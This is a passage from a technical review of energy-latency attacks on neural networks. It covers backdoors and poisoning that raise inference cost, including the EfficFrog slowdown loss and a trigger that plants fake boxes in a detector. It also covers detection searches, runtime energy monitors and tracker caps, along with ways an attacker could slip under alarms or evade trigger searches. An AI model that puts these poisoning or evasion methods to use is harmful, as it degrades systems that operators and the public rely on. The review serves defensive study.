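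The customer can calculate this limit from the network's dimensions without knowing whether the network has been poisoned. The attack may still make a pruned model use more energy than a clean pruned one, and the limit is useful only if the smaller network remains accurate enough. On the sensor data, accuracy began to fall when pruning exceeded 10 per cent. Removing 10 per cent of the hidden neurons from the example network leaves s at 0.89, about the same as the minimum r, so it guarantees almost no protection.

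## Triggers that raise cost without changing the answer

Counting non-zero activations on clean images should expose sponge poisoning, but not a backdoor that causes extra computation only when an input contains a trigger. However, the attacker has to get the trigger into the model's inputs, so the harm depends on how many inputs contain it.

Researchers have built backdoors of this kind that target three bottlenecks in vision models: activation sparsity, early exits and candidate boxes. These backdoors increased resource use by anywhere from about 1 per cent to a factor of three.

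### Activation sparsity

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues assume that the attacker planting their energy backdoor controls the training and adds the trigger to fewer than 5 per cent of the images. The trigger is a ramp, a gradual change in brightness across the whole image. The energy ratios below come from a simulated zero-skipping accelerator.

| Model and dataset | Ratio, normal model | Ratio, backdoored model: clean → triggered | Increase due to trigger | Accuracy (%): normal model; backdoored, clean → triggered |
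|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.866 | 0.863 → 0.873 | 1.2% | 94.5; 94.4 → 92.6 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 0.868 | 0.878 → 0.890 | 1.4% | 72.9; 68.0 → 66.1 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 0.814 | 0.820 → 0.831 | 1.4% | 94.4; 93.2 → 92.0 |
| MobileNetV2, TinyImageNet | 0.807 | 0.823 → 0.832 | 1.1% | 72.7; 69.4 → 60.7 |

The trigger's effect on energy use is very small. Zero-skipping still saved 12 to 18 per cent of the energy on clean images, and the trigger removed at most a tenth of that saving. Even if every image carried the trigger, a device that spends half its energy on inference would lose about ten minutes of a 24-hour charge.

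On TinyImageNet the backdoor was also poorly hidden. The backdoored MobileNetV2 used 2.0 per cent more energy on clean images than the normal model, a bigger difference than the trigger made. A customer with a trusted reference model could in principle detect this, although a check that allowed a margin of 0.02 in the ratio would still accept the model. The backdoor was better hidden on CIFAR-10, where the backdoored ResNet-18 used slightly less energy on clean images than the normal one. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues tested no defences and leave them for future work.

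### Early exits

An earlier backdoor, EfficFrog, had a much larger effect. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Dark Side of Dynamic Routing Neural Networks*, attacked multi-exit versions of VGG19, MobileNet and ResNet56. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* classes EfficFrog as an attack with only partial control of training, but the original paper assumes an attacker who can manipulate the whole process. The method needs that control, because it minimises a special loss on triggered images:

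$$L_{\text{slow}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} d_i\,\lVert F_i(x\oplus r)-U\rVert$$

Here x ⊕ r is an image with the trigger r added, Fᵢ is the list of class probabilities at exit i, and U is the uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability. The weight dᵢ is the share of the network beyond exit i, so the earliest exits count most. The network does not stop at an exit whose output is close to uniform. An ordinary label file cannot record "all classes equally", so a customer who checks the original dataset would find no changes.

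With the trigger on 5 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images, the three networks ran an average of 3.42, 2.92 and 4.04 blocks of layers on triggered inputs. With the trigger on 15 per cent, they ran 4.10, 3.74 and 4.48. Networks without a backdoor ran 1.38, 1.22 and 1.80 blocks in a related experiment, so the increase was by a factor of 2.2 to 3.1. Chen and colleagues describe the slowdown as more than threefold, but they mainly compare their backdoor with two others designed to cause wrong answers. Those triggers produce a confident wrong answer at the first exit, so the network stops after little more than one block. As few as 100 triggered images in training raised the number of blocks by 17 to 31 per cent.

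Chen and colleagues report accuracy only as curves. On clean data, the curves for the backdoored networks lie close to those for the unattacked ones. Accuracy on triggered images is less certain, because no part of the loss rewards correct answers on them. EfficFrog is therefore a weaker example than the energy backdoor of an attack that raises energy use without changing the answer.

### Candidate boxes

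*Event Burst Trigger* (Baek, Lee and Lee, 2026) describes an attack on SpikeYOLO, a spiking object detector for event cameras. These cameras report brightness changes at single pixels instead of taking full pictures. The attacker, who can only alter training data, adds a burst of events to some frames and labels those frames with many overlapping boxes around objects that do not exist. The detector learns to propose thousands of boxes when the burst appears, and non-maximum suppression then deletes most of them. The paper cites a 2024 backdoor that targeted the same step in detectors for ordinary images.

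The table shows some of their results on driving scenes. Average precision is a score between 0 and 1 that rewards a detector for finding real objects and penalises false detections.

| Trigger, share of frames poisoned, density of fake boxes | Candidate boxes | Suppression time (ms) | Total time (ms) | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model | not given | 0.165 | 42.6 | 0.666 |
| Local patch, 10%, full | 5,695 | 2.245 | 45.1 | 0.646 |
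| Noise over the frame, 10%, half | 5,417 | 1.935 | 44.5 | 0.645 |
| Noise over the frame, 20%, full | 10,495 | 6.660 | 49.5 | 0.567 |

In the strongest setting, suppression took about 40 times as long, but the total time per frame rose by only 16 per cent, as speed fell from 23.5 to 20.2 frames per second. The paper gives 21.9 per cent, which implies a faster normal model than the one in its table. This setting lowered average precision by 0.099, about 15 per cent of the normal score, and a customer who knew what score to expect would probably object. The milder noise setting is more dangerous in this respect because it lowered average precision by only 0.021.

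On a small Nvidia board for edge devices, the trigger made suppression take 3.87 times as long and raised minimum processor use from 53 to 75 per cent. Neurons also fired more often, almost four times as often at one of the three levels that propose boxes. A spiking network uses energy when its neurons fire, so the trigger increased the network's energy use as well as the time spent on suppression.

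Someone could find evidence of this backdoor by searching the training data for frames with many overlapping, empty boxes. Making the boxes tiny to hide them weakens the attack. Boxes of 8 by 8 pixels raised suppression time to 2.78 ms, but boxes of 2 by 2 pixels raised it to only 0.53 ms, because the detector is not designed to detect objects that small.

Preserving the answers limits how much an attacker can slow a detector. In *Detector Collapse*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) dropped that restriction and trained detectors to fill their output with false objects. When the trigger was in view, a small YOLOv5 detector took 137.5 ms per image on a desktop graphics card instead of 6.3 ms, about 22 times as long. Its average precision was 0.021, compared with 0.326 for a normal model on the same images, so the owner would notice the failure immediately.

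Zhang and colleagues tested two repairs on this detector. Average precision with the trigger stayed below 0.13 after fine-tuning on clean images, and pruning did not restore it at any rate they tried. They judged both repairs by accuracy alone, so it is unknown whether either shortened the delay.

### Why a search by label can miss the trigger

Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that moves images of every kind into one class. The energy backdoor's trigger does not have that effect. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images in each of ten classes, and the backdoored ResNet-18 classified 92.6 per cent of them correctly with the trigger on. Even if all of the roughly 740 errors landed in the class "dog", the model would put only about 1,740 of the 10,000 images, or 17 per cent, in that class. A successful label backdoor sends nearly all images to one class, and because Neural Cleanse searches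 for triggers that do this, its search does not favour the energy trigger.

EfficFrog should escape detection for a different reason. Suppose an exit gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 and divides the rest equally among nine other classes, so "dog" gets about 0.006. With the trigger on, all ten classes get about 0.1, and a small extra change is enough to make the exit choose any of them. The search might therefore use the trigger, but it would do so for every class, so all ten patches would shrink together and none would be unusually small. A defender who also compared the typical patch size with that of a trusted model might notice the difference.

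The detector backdoor may still have a target class, because every fake box needs a class label. If the attacker gives all the fake boxes the same class, a defender could search for a small pattern that produces boxes of that class. The search would have to count boxes before non-maximum suppression, which removes most of them. Baek and colleagues do not state which class they used.

All of this is inferred from how the methods work, and there appear to be no published tests of Neural Cleanse on any of these backdoors.

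### What the STRIP tests found

STRIP has been the more popular test. Both published results fit the expectation that it fails when a trigger does not force a particular prediction.

Chen and colleagues found that STRIP could hardly distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones, because both had similar entropy when blended with other inputs. They say they tested two existing defences but report results only for STRIP. Somewhat surprisingly, the triggered inputs did not stand out by having unusually high entropy. Blending may have faded the trigger too much, or the test may have measured entropy at the last exit, which the slowdown loss does not target.

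Baek and colleagues had to adapt STRIP because an object detector reports many objects instead of one class. They blended each frame with 50 others and averaged the detector's highest confidence in a chosen class. They tested this on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered frames at five noise strengths. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test, was between 0.49 and 0.55. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of clean frames, STRIP caught 4.7 to 9.9 per cent of triggered ones.

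This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because clean frames scored only 0.014 on average. A detection counted only if its confidence was at least 0.25, and a blend without one scored zero, so at most about 6 per cent of the blends of clean frames can have contained a detection. Averaging two event frames seems to have kept the detector from finding almost anything, with or without a trigger. Baek and colleagues did not run the same test on an ordinary label backdoor, which would have shown whether this version of STRIP can detect anything. The strongest noise also gave slightly higher scores than clean frames, as it should if STRIP works, and a better way of blending might make that difference clearer.

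### Searching for a pattern that raises cost

The natural replacement is to keep the search and change what it looks for. Let C(x) be the cost of one inference on image x, and let A(x) = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ be the same image with a candidate pattern on it, as in Neural Cleanse. The defender then solves

$$\min_{m,\delta}\ \lVert \delta\odot m\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C\big(A(x_i)\big)\ \ge\ (1+\tau)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C(x_i)$$

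The defender looks for the smallest pattern that raises the average energy the network uses on n clean images by at least a fraction τ (tau).

| | Search by label | Search by cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern must | Move nearly all images into class k | Raise average cost by a share τ |
| Searches needed | One per class | One per kind of cost |
| Suspicious result | A patch much smaller than those for other classes | A pattern much smaller than a clean model would need |
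| Source of comparison | The other classes of the same model | A trusted model or a fixed limit |

The last row shows the main drawback. For a model with 200 classes, Neural Cleanse produces 200 patch sizes and can identify an outlier among them without needing another model for comparison. A cost search produces only one pattern, and the defender can conclude little from its size without knowing how large a pattern a clean model would need.

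The defender also needs a gradient to follow, but energy use and running time often change in steps. For activation sparsity, the defender could use the attacker's own smooth substitute for counting non-zero activations. For early exits, the defender could measure how close each exit's output is to a uniform distribution. Detectors are harder. *Overload* (2023) notes that earlier attacks on non-maximum suppression needed a lot of computation because they evaluated gradients for every pair of boxes, or about 55 million pairs for 10,495 boxes. Detector Collapse avoids this by raising the detector's confidence that each region contains an object, and a defender could do the same. Measured time or power has no gradient, so the defender would have to try patterns and measure each one, and noise could easily hide a 1 per cent difference.

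A search for triggers is likely to raise false alarms because clean models also have inputs that use a lot of energy. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues tested flat-coloured images on ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, these had an average energy ratio of 0.885, compared with 0.873 for triggered images, although on MobileNetV2 the triggered images used more energy than the flat ones. A search allowed to change the whole image could therefore find a flat colour in a clean model and report it as a trigger. Object detectors can also be slowed without a backdoor. In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) found a single pattern that does this on many different images.

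EfficFrog offers some encouraging evidence. Before planting the backdoor, Chen and colleagues optimised the trigger against a clean network with fixed weights to make the exits as unsure as possible, which is very nearly the search a defender would run. On images with that trigger, the highest class probability was mostly between 0.9 and 1.0 in the clean networks and between 0.2 and 0.4 in the backdoored ones. That gap should be wide enough for a threshold to separate the two. However, a defender who searched harder or allowed a larger patch might also find a pattern that raises computation in the clean network. The margin is far smaller for the energy backdoor, because τ would have to be about 0.01 to catch it.

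Attackers have run the search on these vision models, but no published defence appears to have used it to decide whether a classifier or detector is safe, so its use as a defence here seems to be only an inference so far.

An attacker who expected such a search could choose a trigger that it handles badly, such as the ramp. If the overlay weight of one half simply halves the ramp's values, the ramp changes the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 180 in total (each value runs from 0 to 1), while a patch of 5 by 5 pixels can change them by at most 75. A search that minimises the total change would therefore rank almost any small patch ahead of the planted ramp. Limiting the change to any single value would favour the ramp instead, so the defender would have to search under both rules and accept the false alarms from each.

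A real object used as a trigger would be even harder to find. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on varied pictures of a basketball, and a real ball then set off the backdoor in 76 per cent of frames taken from different angles. With a fixed picture of a basketball, the figure was only 48 per cent. A search for one fixed patch might find a rough likeness of the ball or nothing at all.

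## Energy and activation monitoring while the model runs

A backdoor trigger that escapes every search before deployment still increases the energy the model uses on inputs that carry it. An operator who measures the energy of each inference could notice the attack as it happens, without knowing what the trigger looks like. The same measurements could reveal sponge examples, or weights edited after the customer accepted the model, both of which energy tests before deployment would miss.

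### A cut-off on energy or time

In the paper that introduced sponge examples, Shumailov and colleagues proposed a cut-off for the time or energy an inference can use. Before deployment, the operator measures how much natural inputs use and sets the cut-off. If an inference later exceeds it, the system returns an error. The researchers did not test this procedure or recommend how far above the measurements for natural inputs the cut-off should be.

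Their measurements suggest that an energy cut-off would work well for translation. In their simulator, an English-to-German model used 1,572 millijoules on an average short input, with a standard deviation of 302, and 48,446 on a sponge example. A cut-off at twice the average would be about five standard deviations above it, and would limit the attacker to doubling the energy of a request instead of multiplying it by 31. The operator would still need to limit the number of requests, because each stopped request still uses energy up to the cut-off.

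This defence would disadvantage people who submit unusual text. Unfamiliar words take more tokens, and an English-to-French model used 2.8 times as much energy on random strings as on natural sentences. Genuine requests full of rare names, part numbers or typing mistakes probably fall in between. An operator who profiled only well-edited sentences could easily set the cut-off too low for them. Gu and colleagues describe this as the general trade-off of a limit, which doesn't have to recognise attacks but penalises legitimate inputs that exceed it.

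For image classifiers, stopping an inference that uses too much energy saves almost no energy. The strongest sponge images raised ResNet-18's simulated energy from 51.7 to 53.4 millijoules, or about 3 per cent. If the energy used by natural images follows a bell curve, only 1 per cent of them exceed 52.9 millijoules. Stopping the inference on a sponge image at that level would save less than 1 per cent of its energy and lose the classification, so it makes more sense to raise an alarm and let the inference finish.

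### Planning for the worst case

A cut-off also does little for a system that needs its answer on time. In a moving car, an error message may be no better than a late detection. Shumailov and colleagues therefore recommend designing real-time systems for worst-case performance, with a fallback if necessary, such as slowing to a stop in the lane and alerting the driver. However, Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker can trigger a safety fallback to deny service.

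How much extra energy a system must plan for depends on what the attack targets. An attack on activation sparsity can multiply energy use by at most 1 divided by the clean energy ratio, even for a poisoned model. ResNet-18's ratio on natural images was 0.871, so a battery sized for the worst case needs at most 1.15 times the average energy. For DenseNet-161, a larger classifier with a ratio of 0.711, the figure is 1.41. Providing 31 times the average energy for every translation would be far less practical.

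### Baselines taken from a poisoned model

The cut-off procedure assumes that natural inputs use a normal amount of energy on the profiled model, but this is not true of a model poisoned by the method of Cinà and colleagues.

Suppose that a clean model uses 100 units of energy on an average image, with a standard deviation of 1, and that an attack adds the same amount to every image. The operator sets an alarm at the 99th percentile, the level that 1 per cent of the profiled images exceed. The table shows how many ordinary images would set off the alarm at the energy increases that te Lintelo and colleagues reported for SkipSponge (2.1 and 4.0 per cent) and sponge poisoning (22.6 per cent).

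| Energy increase | Flagged, alarm set on the attacked model | Flagged, alarm set on a trusted clean model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| 2.1% | 1% | 41% |
| 4.0% | 1% | 95% |
| 22.6% | 1% | Nearly 100% |

If the alarm threshold is calibrated on the attacked model, energy use will look normal however strong the attack is. Calibrating it on the clean model reveals the attack, but refusing every flagged input would then shut down the service and achieve the attacker's aim. A high share of flagged inputs is instead a reason to replace the model, while continuing to answer requests for as long as the hardware can cope.

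The assumed spread of 1 per cent is close to what Shumailov and colleagues found in simulation. Across seven image classifiers, the standard deviation of energy use on natural inputs was between 0.5 and 1.0 per cent of the average. Energy use may vary more with other models and datasets, which would make small attacks harder to detect.

The share of inputs flagged is also more sensitive than any single alarm. In the illustration, a 0.5 per cent increase would raise the share from 1 to 3.4 per cent. Out of 1,000 images, the operator would expect about 34 alarms instead of 10, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 20.

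A trusted baseline is as hard to obtain while the model runs as it is before deployment, unless the attack happens after deployment. If someone edits the weights of a model already in service, the operator can use earlier readings as the clean baseline. This doesn't work if the monitor keeps updating the baseline, because an attacker could raise energy use in small steps and the baseline would rise with it.

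Defenders can also use a backdoored model as its own baseline if the profiling images do not contain the trigger, but the trigger's effect may be too small to detect reliably. The energy backdoor's trigger raised ResNet-18's energy by 1.2 per cent, so with a 1 per cent spread the alarm would catch only about 13 per cent of triggered images. EfficFrog should be easier to detect because it at least doubled the number of blocks a network ran, although clean inputs to a multi-exit network also vary in how many blocks they need.

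### Counting active neurons

A monitor can count non-zero activations instead of measuring energy. Gu and colleagues list activation-sparsity monitoring as a lightweight way to detect sponge inputs. They appear to cite *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (Müller and Quiring, 2024), which explains why some images activate more neurons and proposes two new attacks. Müller and Quiring did not build or test a monitor, so their study supports activation sparsity as a signal but does not show that a defence based on it works.

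They found that images with large, evenly coloured areas tend to produce the most activity. A convolution responds to patterns, and a flat surface has few, so the outputs cluster around zero. Batch normalisation then rescales and shifts them. If the channel's multiplier γ is positive, an output x remains positive after this step only if it exceeds

$$\theta=\mu-\frac{\beta s}{\gamma}$$

Here μ and s are the channel's average and standard deviation recorded during training, and β is its bias. In common networks such as ResNet, θ was more often negative than positive. Values clustered narrowly around zero can therefore all pass through ReLU, while a textured image produces a wider range of values, some of which fall below θ and become zero. Most of the effect arises in the first few layers, so a monitor might need to count only in those layers.

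Sponge inputs raise the count of active values more than they raise energy use. On ResNet-18, the strongest sponge images in Shumailov and colleagues' experiments raised the share of active values after ReLU from 59.6 to 68.5 per cent, a relative rise of 15 per cent, while energy rose 3 per cent. The count also does not depend on temperature. A zero-skipping chip already has to identify zeros, so adding a counter should take little extra energy.

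Natural images limit what the count can show. Müller and Quiring measured 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, and compared the 100 with the most active values to three sets of crafted images. The table gives the average share of active values after ReLU for some of their models.

| Model | All photographs | 100 densest photographs | Densest crafted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.592 | 0.680 | 0.710 |
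| ResNet-50 | 0.517 | 0.575 | 0.600 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.511 | 0.551 | 0.581 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.478 | 0.513 | 0.556 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.621 | 0.669 | 0.684 |

On ResNet-18, the densest photographs activated slightly more neurons than sponge examples made with either of the older methods. An alarm at the 99th percentile would catch these photographs and probably most of the crafted images, but it would also flag 400 other photographs. If one image in 1,000 were an attack and the alarm caught every attack, about ten of every eleven flagged images would be harmless. An attacker could also send the dense photographs themselves. Nothing is wrong with any of them individually, so the operator could notice only that an unusual number were arriving.

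Some cameras record flat scenes all day, such as open sky or water, so the operator should profile the model on images from where it will run. Fine-tuning can also adapt the model to such scenes. When Müller and Quiring fine-tuned ResNet-18 on 2,510 flat images, sparsity on similar images rose by an average of 4.5 per cent. Fine-tuning on the same number of random images brought no gain.

However, flatness is not a reliable substitute for measurement. Shumailov and colleagues found that greenhouses and howler monkeys were among the densest classes on ResNet-18, while wings and spotlights were among the sparsest. The flatness explanation would suggest the opposite order, because pictures of wings and spotlights often have plain backgrounds.

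A small trusted model might help to show whether high activity comes from a dense image or a poisoned model, though this appears to be untested. Müller and Quiring ranked photographs by density on each network and found an average rank correlation of 0.636 between networks, so the same image was denser on both networks in about 82 per cent of pairs. If an image produces unusually high activity in the deployed model but normal activity in the trusted one, the deployed model is the more likely cause. Running the trusted model on one image in 100 would keep the extra energy low.

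### Temperature and load

Physical energy readings are much less precise than simulated ones. Shumailov and colleagues measured a small image classifier on a graphics card and found a standard deviation of more than 15 per cent, and the readings became less stable as the card heated up. In some cases, energy and latency differed by up to a factor of 10 between two servers with similar configurations, so a threshold set on one machine might be useless on another.

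Detection was more successful with MobileNetV2 on an ordinary processor, where sponge images used 1.5 per cent more energy than natural ones. Once the temperature had settled, which took about 30,000 inferences, roughly 100 measurements of each kind were enough to tell the two groups apart. About three times as many were needed when the temperature was unstable. However, the researchers knew which images belonged to which group. An operator would not know this, and a few sponge images among thousands of natural ones would barely change the average.

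Averaging suits poisoned models better, because the attack affects every input. Suppose a poisoned model uses 1.5 per cent more energy and each reading has an error of 15 per cent. If the errors are independent and the clean average is known, about 1,000 inferences would usually be enough to detect the difference. Temperature makes the errors correlated, because a hot afternoon shifts all the readings in the same direction. Running a fixed set of test images at intervals on the same machine would help distinguish a change in the model from a change in the weather or the users' requests.

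Inference time is often easier to measure than energy, but other jobs on a shared server can lengthen it. In Shumailov and colleagues' experiments with a translation model, energy was also the more stable measure.

### Remembering past queries

A service can also look for signs that an attacker is searching for expensive inputs. In query-history detection, it stores a compact summary of each recent query and compares new queries with the stored ones. Many near-duplicates suggest that someone is changing an input step by step to see what happens. Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner developed this idea against attacks meant to cause wrong answers, and Müller and Quiring cite their work.

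Such a system should be able to detect the original search for sponge examples. Shumailov and colleagues used a genetic algorithm that kept the inputs that used the most energy or took the longest, then combined them to make new ones. For text, it joined part of one input to part of another. They sent Microsoft's translator about 200,000 queries. They suspected that the service was caching results, because it responded almost immediately when they repeated a slow input. The search still found new slow inputs, so caching exact copies was not enough to stop it.

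Müller and Quiring showed that an attacker can avoid the genetic algorithm's search, which took 25 to 106 minutes per image. They instead filled each image with random pixels close to a single colour, which took negligible time. The images also worked on models other than the one used to choose the settings, so an attacker need not query the target beforehand. A similarity check could still group many images of the same colour, but the attacker could vary the colour with little effect on activation density. Photographs that produce dense activations would be even harder to link, since they need not resemble each other.

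Requests to a poisoned model come from ordinary users, so their history won't look suspicious. Images that contain a trigger may not be near-duplicates either, if the trigger is small and the images otherwise differ.

### Crafted inputs to spiking networks

Spiking networks are a useful test of how sensitive a monitor would have to be, because their energy use depends strongly on the input. Raptis and Stratigopoulos attacked three of them in July 2026. Two of the networks processed event-camera recordings, one of handwritten digits and the other of hand gestures, and the third recognised spoken digits. They counted synaptic operations, one for each connection that a spike travels along.

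They tried two attacks, one that computed a separate change for every input and one that applied a single fixed pattern to all of them. The last column of the table is calculated from their results, assuming that clean costs follow a bell curve. It gives the largest standard deviation, as a share of the average, at which a 99th-percentile alarm would catch about half of the attacked inputs.

| Task and attack | Increase in operations | Accuracy, clean → attacked (%) | Largest workable spread |
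|---|---|---|---|
| Written digits, individual | 1.50 | 98.2 → 97.7 | 21% |
| Spoken digits, individual | 1.61 | 76.2 → 76.1 | 26% |
| Gestures, individual | 2.60 | 86.7 → 85.2 | 69% |
| Written digits, universal | 1.19 | 98.2 → 90.2 | 8% |
| Spoken digits, universal | 1.24 | 76.2 → 65.8 | 10% |
| Gestures, universal | 1.09 | 86.7 → 81.1 | 4% |

Raptis and Stratigopoulos do not report the spread of energy use across clean inputs, but their gesture results allow a rough estimate. The individual attack increased operations by an average factor of 2.60 per input, while average energy across all inputs rose by a factor of only 2.47. A gap like this can arise when the attack has a larger relative effect on inputs that originally needed fewer operations. The gap would imply a spread of about 29 per cent if the attack added the same number of operations to every gesture, or about 23 per cent if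 it pushed every gesture to the same total. These estimates suggest that a monitor could usually distinguish the individually crafted gestures from normal variation but would miss most gestures carrying the universal pattern.

The universal pattern is easier to detect over many inputs. With a spread of 25 per cent, about 80 inferences would usually be enough to detect a 9 per cent rise in the average, provided the scenes stayed similar. But a busier room could easily produce the same rise, so the pattern itself may be a better signal. In the tests it changed the same 30,465 of 47.5 million input positions every time. Because clean recordings contain few events, averaging a few hundred inputs should make those positions stand out. Raptis and Stratigopoulos mention input monitoring only as future work.

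A monitor that tracked only response time could miss even a strong attack. The individually altered handwritten digits made the network perform 50% more operations, but it settled on its answer about 32 milliseconds earlier than usual in a 300-millisecond recording.

Altering each gesture separately is the easiest attack to notice and the hardest to carry out, because each altered gesture took an average of four minutes to compute on a data-centre graphics card, far too slow for a live camera. The universal pattern took about a minute to prepare and could then run indefinitely. At one gesture a second, it would use an estimated 70 joules a day, less than 2 per cent of the capacity of a typical watch battery.

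An attacker who knew the alarm level could stay just below it. With a 25 per cent spread, that would still allow an increase of up to 58 per cent on an average gesture, several times the increase caused by the universal pattern.

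## Limits on work in object detectors and trackers

Unlike an alarm on energy use, a limit on how much work a stage accepts does not depend on recognising the attack. Researchers have tested such limits on object detectors and trackers, which follow detected objects from one video frame to the next. Most tests measured time, not energy.

### How false boxes slow a detector and a tracker

A detector gives each candidate box a confidence score. In its simplest form, non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box that overlaps it strongly, and repeats the process with the remaining boxes. If 100 boxes surround one pedestrian, the first round compares the top box with the other 99 and deletes them all. If 100 false boxes are scattered across the image, no round deletes anything, and the algorithm makes 99 + 98 + … + 1 = 4,950 comparisons.

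Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, found that the cause of the delay depends on the hardware. The comparisons take most of the time on small boards for edge devices, but moving data between the graphics processor and the main processor takes longer on desktop graphics cards.

The surviving boxes go to the tracker, which keeps a track for each object it is following. It predicts where each object will appear next and compares the predictions with the new boxes, so M tracks and N boxes give M × N pairs. An unmatched box can start a new track. The tracker keeps an unmatched track for a while, often 30 frames, in case the object is only hidden, so tracks from false boxes accumulate. Even if the detector passes on only 10 boxes per frame, an attacker could build up about 300 tracks and force 3,000 comparisons per frame.

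### Admission caps and emission caps

Gu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of limit in their survey. An admission cap limits the number of items that enter a computationally intensive stage, which bounds the work done there. An emission cap limits the number of results that leave a stage, but may not reduce the work done inside it.

Ultralytics, a common software package for YOLO detectors, admits at most 30,000 boxes to suppression and passes on at most 300 survivors by default. Lowering the second limit does not shorten suppression, because the program applies it only after suppression finishes. It would shorten suppression if the program stopped once it had enough survivors, since finding 10 survivors among n boxes takes at most 10n comparisons.

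Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025), in *Latency NMS Attacks*, lowered this emission cap from 300 to 10. The number of reported boxes under four attacks fell from 152–300 to 6–8, close to the 5 reported for clean images. As Gu and colleagues point out, this does not show that suppression did less work, because a count taken after the cap cannot exceed it. They do not explain why an attack that produced 300 reported boxes under the old cap would produce fewer than 10 under the new one. The lower cap helps the tracker, which receives fewer boxes per frame, but its pool can still grow.

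The same experiments give better support for admission caps. YOLOv5 passes at most 25,000 candidates to suppression, and YOLOv8 at most 8,000. When suppression runs on an ordinary processor, an attack could delay it by up to 2 seconds in YOLOv5 but by less than half a second in YOLOv8. These estimates come from timing suppression on artificial sets of boxes.

Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that current attacks on suppression have very little practical effect. They found that no attack could produce enough boxes to exceed a time budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds on a graphics processor. Wang and colleagues used a budget of 33 milliseconds, the time per frame at 30 frames per second, and two of the attacks exceeded it even on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. The two groups therefore disagree partly about how quickly a detector needs to respond.

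### Admission caps inside a tracker

*TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) adds admission caps to ByteTrack, a widely used tracker. ByteTrack matches tracks with boxes in three stages, first using confident boxes, then less certain ones, and finally checking tracks it has not yet confirmed. Before each stage, TrackShield shortens the lists of tracks and boxes, keeping the longest-running tracks and the most confident boxes.

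The researchers set each cap at the 99th percentile of the counts on clean video, with a 1 per cent margin in the timing tests. On the main test video, the first stage admitted at most 24 tracks and 20 boxes, the second 4 tracks and 19 boxes, and the third 2 tracks and 4 boxes. The tracker could therefore compare at most 24 × 20 + 4 × 19 + 2 × 4 = 564 pairs per frame.

TrackShield also monitors the tracker for unusual counts. It allows at most 15 new tracks when a frame looks abnormal. When at least three of the last five frames look abnormal, it also deletes any track that meets two of three conditions: low age, few recent matches and low confidence.

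The researchers tested these measures on a Jetson AGX Orin, an Nvidia board for edge devices, against SlowTrack, an attack that fills the pool with false tracks.

| Input and defence | Average tracks in pool | Tracking time (ms) | 99th percentile of total time (ms) | Frames over 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 20.5 | 3.27 | 41.4 | 0% |
| Attack, none | 1,677.7 | 139.90 | 190.9 | 100% |
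| Attack, limit on new tracks and pruning | 365.0 | 44.18 | 94.6 | 100% |
| Attack, admission caps only | 489.7 | 12.62 | 58.4 | 79.6% |
| Attack, all measures | 1.8 | 6.27 | 48.8 | 0.7% |

The detector already had an emission cap of 500 boxes per frame in all these runs, but without further protection the attack filled the pool with almost 1,700 tracks. The admission caps alone removed most of the delay but did not bring most frames under 50 milliseconds, because tracks left out of the comparisons stayed in the pool, where the tracker still had to predict their positions and sort them. Many of these tracks never expired, so the pool kept growing until the researchers added pruning.

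The 50-millisecond deadline makes pruning look more decisive than it was. With admission caps alone, 99 per cent of frames finished within 58.4 milliseconds, so a 60-millisecond deadline would have reduced the misses from 79.6 per cent to under 1 per cent. The researchers chose 50 milliseconds because even the clean pipeline exceeded the usual 33-millisecond deadline.

The full defence also worked on five other videos, where tracking was 24.5 to 26.9 times faster than without it. On a seventh video, the attack barely enlarged the pool. However, the researchers calibrated the caps on clean frames from the same videos used for testing. A car that moved from a quiet road to a crowded crossing could exceed its caps without any attack, and the tracker would then ignore some real people.

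The energy saving is unknown. The board ran in its highest power mode with its clock speeds locked, so finishing a frame sooner may not have reduced energy use in proportion to the time saved.

### Timely output without accurate tracking

On clean video, TrackShield added about 1 millisecond per frame and lowered a standard tracking score from 57.57 to 56.51. This score penalises missed objects, false detections and confused identities. The researchers measured it using detector settings that kept more boxes and caps that admitted up to 1,986 pairs, a different set-up from the one that tracked in 6.27 milliseconds.

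Under attack, a tracker defended by TrackShield responds on time but detects almost none of the people in view. The test frames contained 12,075 labelled boxes around real people. The undefended tracker missed 8,263 of them and reported 189,508 false ones. With TrackShield, the false boxes fell to 36, but the tracker missed 12,047 real ones. Confident false boxes can displace real ones under the caps, and pruning deletes every new track for as long as the alarm lasts. Changing the pruning rule to spare new tracks in their first frame enlarged the pool again, and the tracker still missed more than 95 per cent of the real boxes.

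Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues argue that late output is worse than poor output that arrives on time, because late output leaves the rest of the system acting on outdated information, while timely output gives a fallback the chance to respond. But the tracker would also have to send the fallback a warning, because its empty list of objects looks the same as its output for an empty road. The caps could provide that warning, since in the accuracy tests at least one cap took effect on every attacked frame, compared with 11 per cent of clean frames.

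Some heavy computation also happens before the caps apply. The researchers tested a second tracker, BoT-SORT, with re-identification, in which a neural network describes the appearance of each detected object. The attack raised its tracking time from 0.11 to 26.65 seconds per frame, and TrackShield reduced this only to 10.94 seconds. Re-identification took about 10.85 of those seconds because it processed every box the detector passed on. An admission cap placed before re-identification would limit this computation too.

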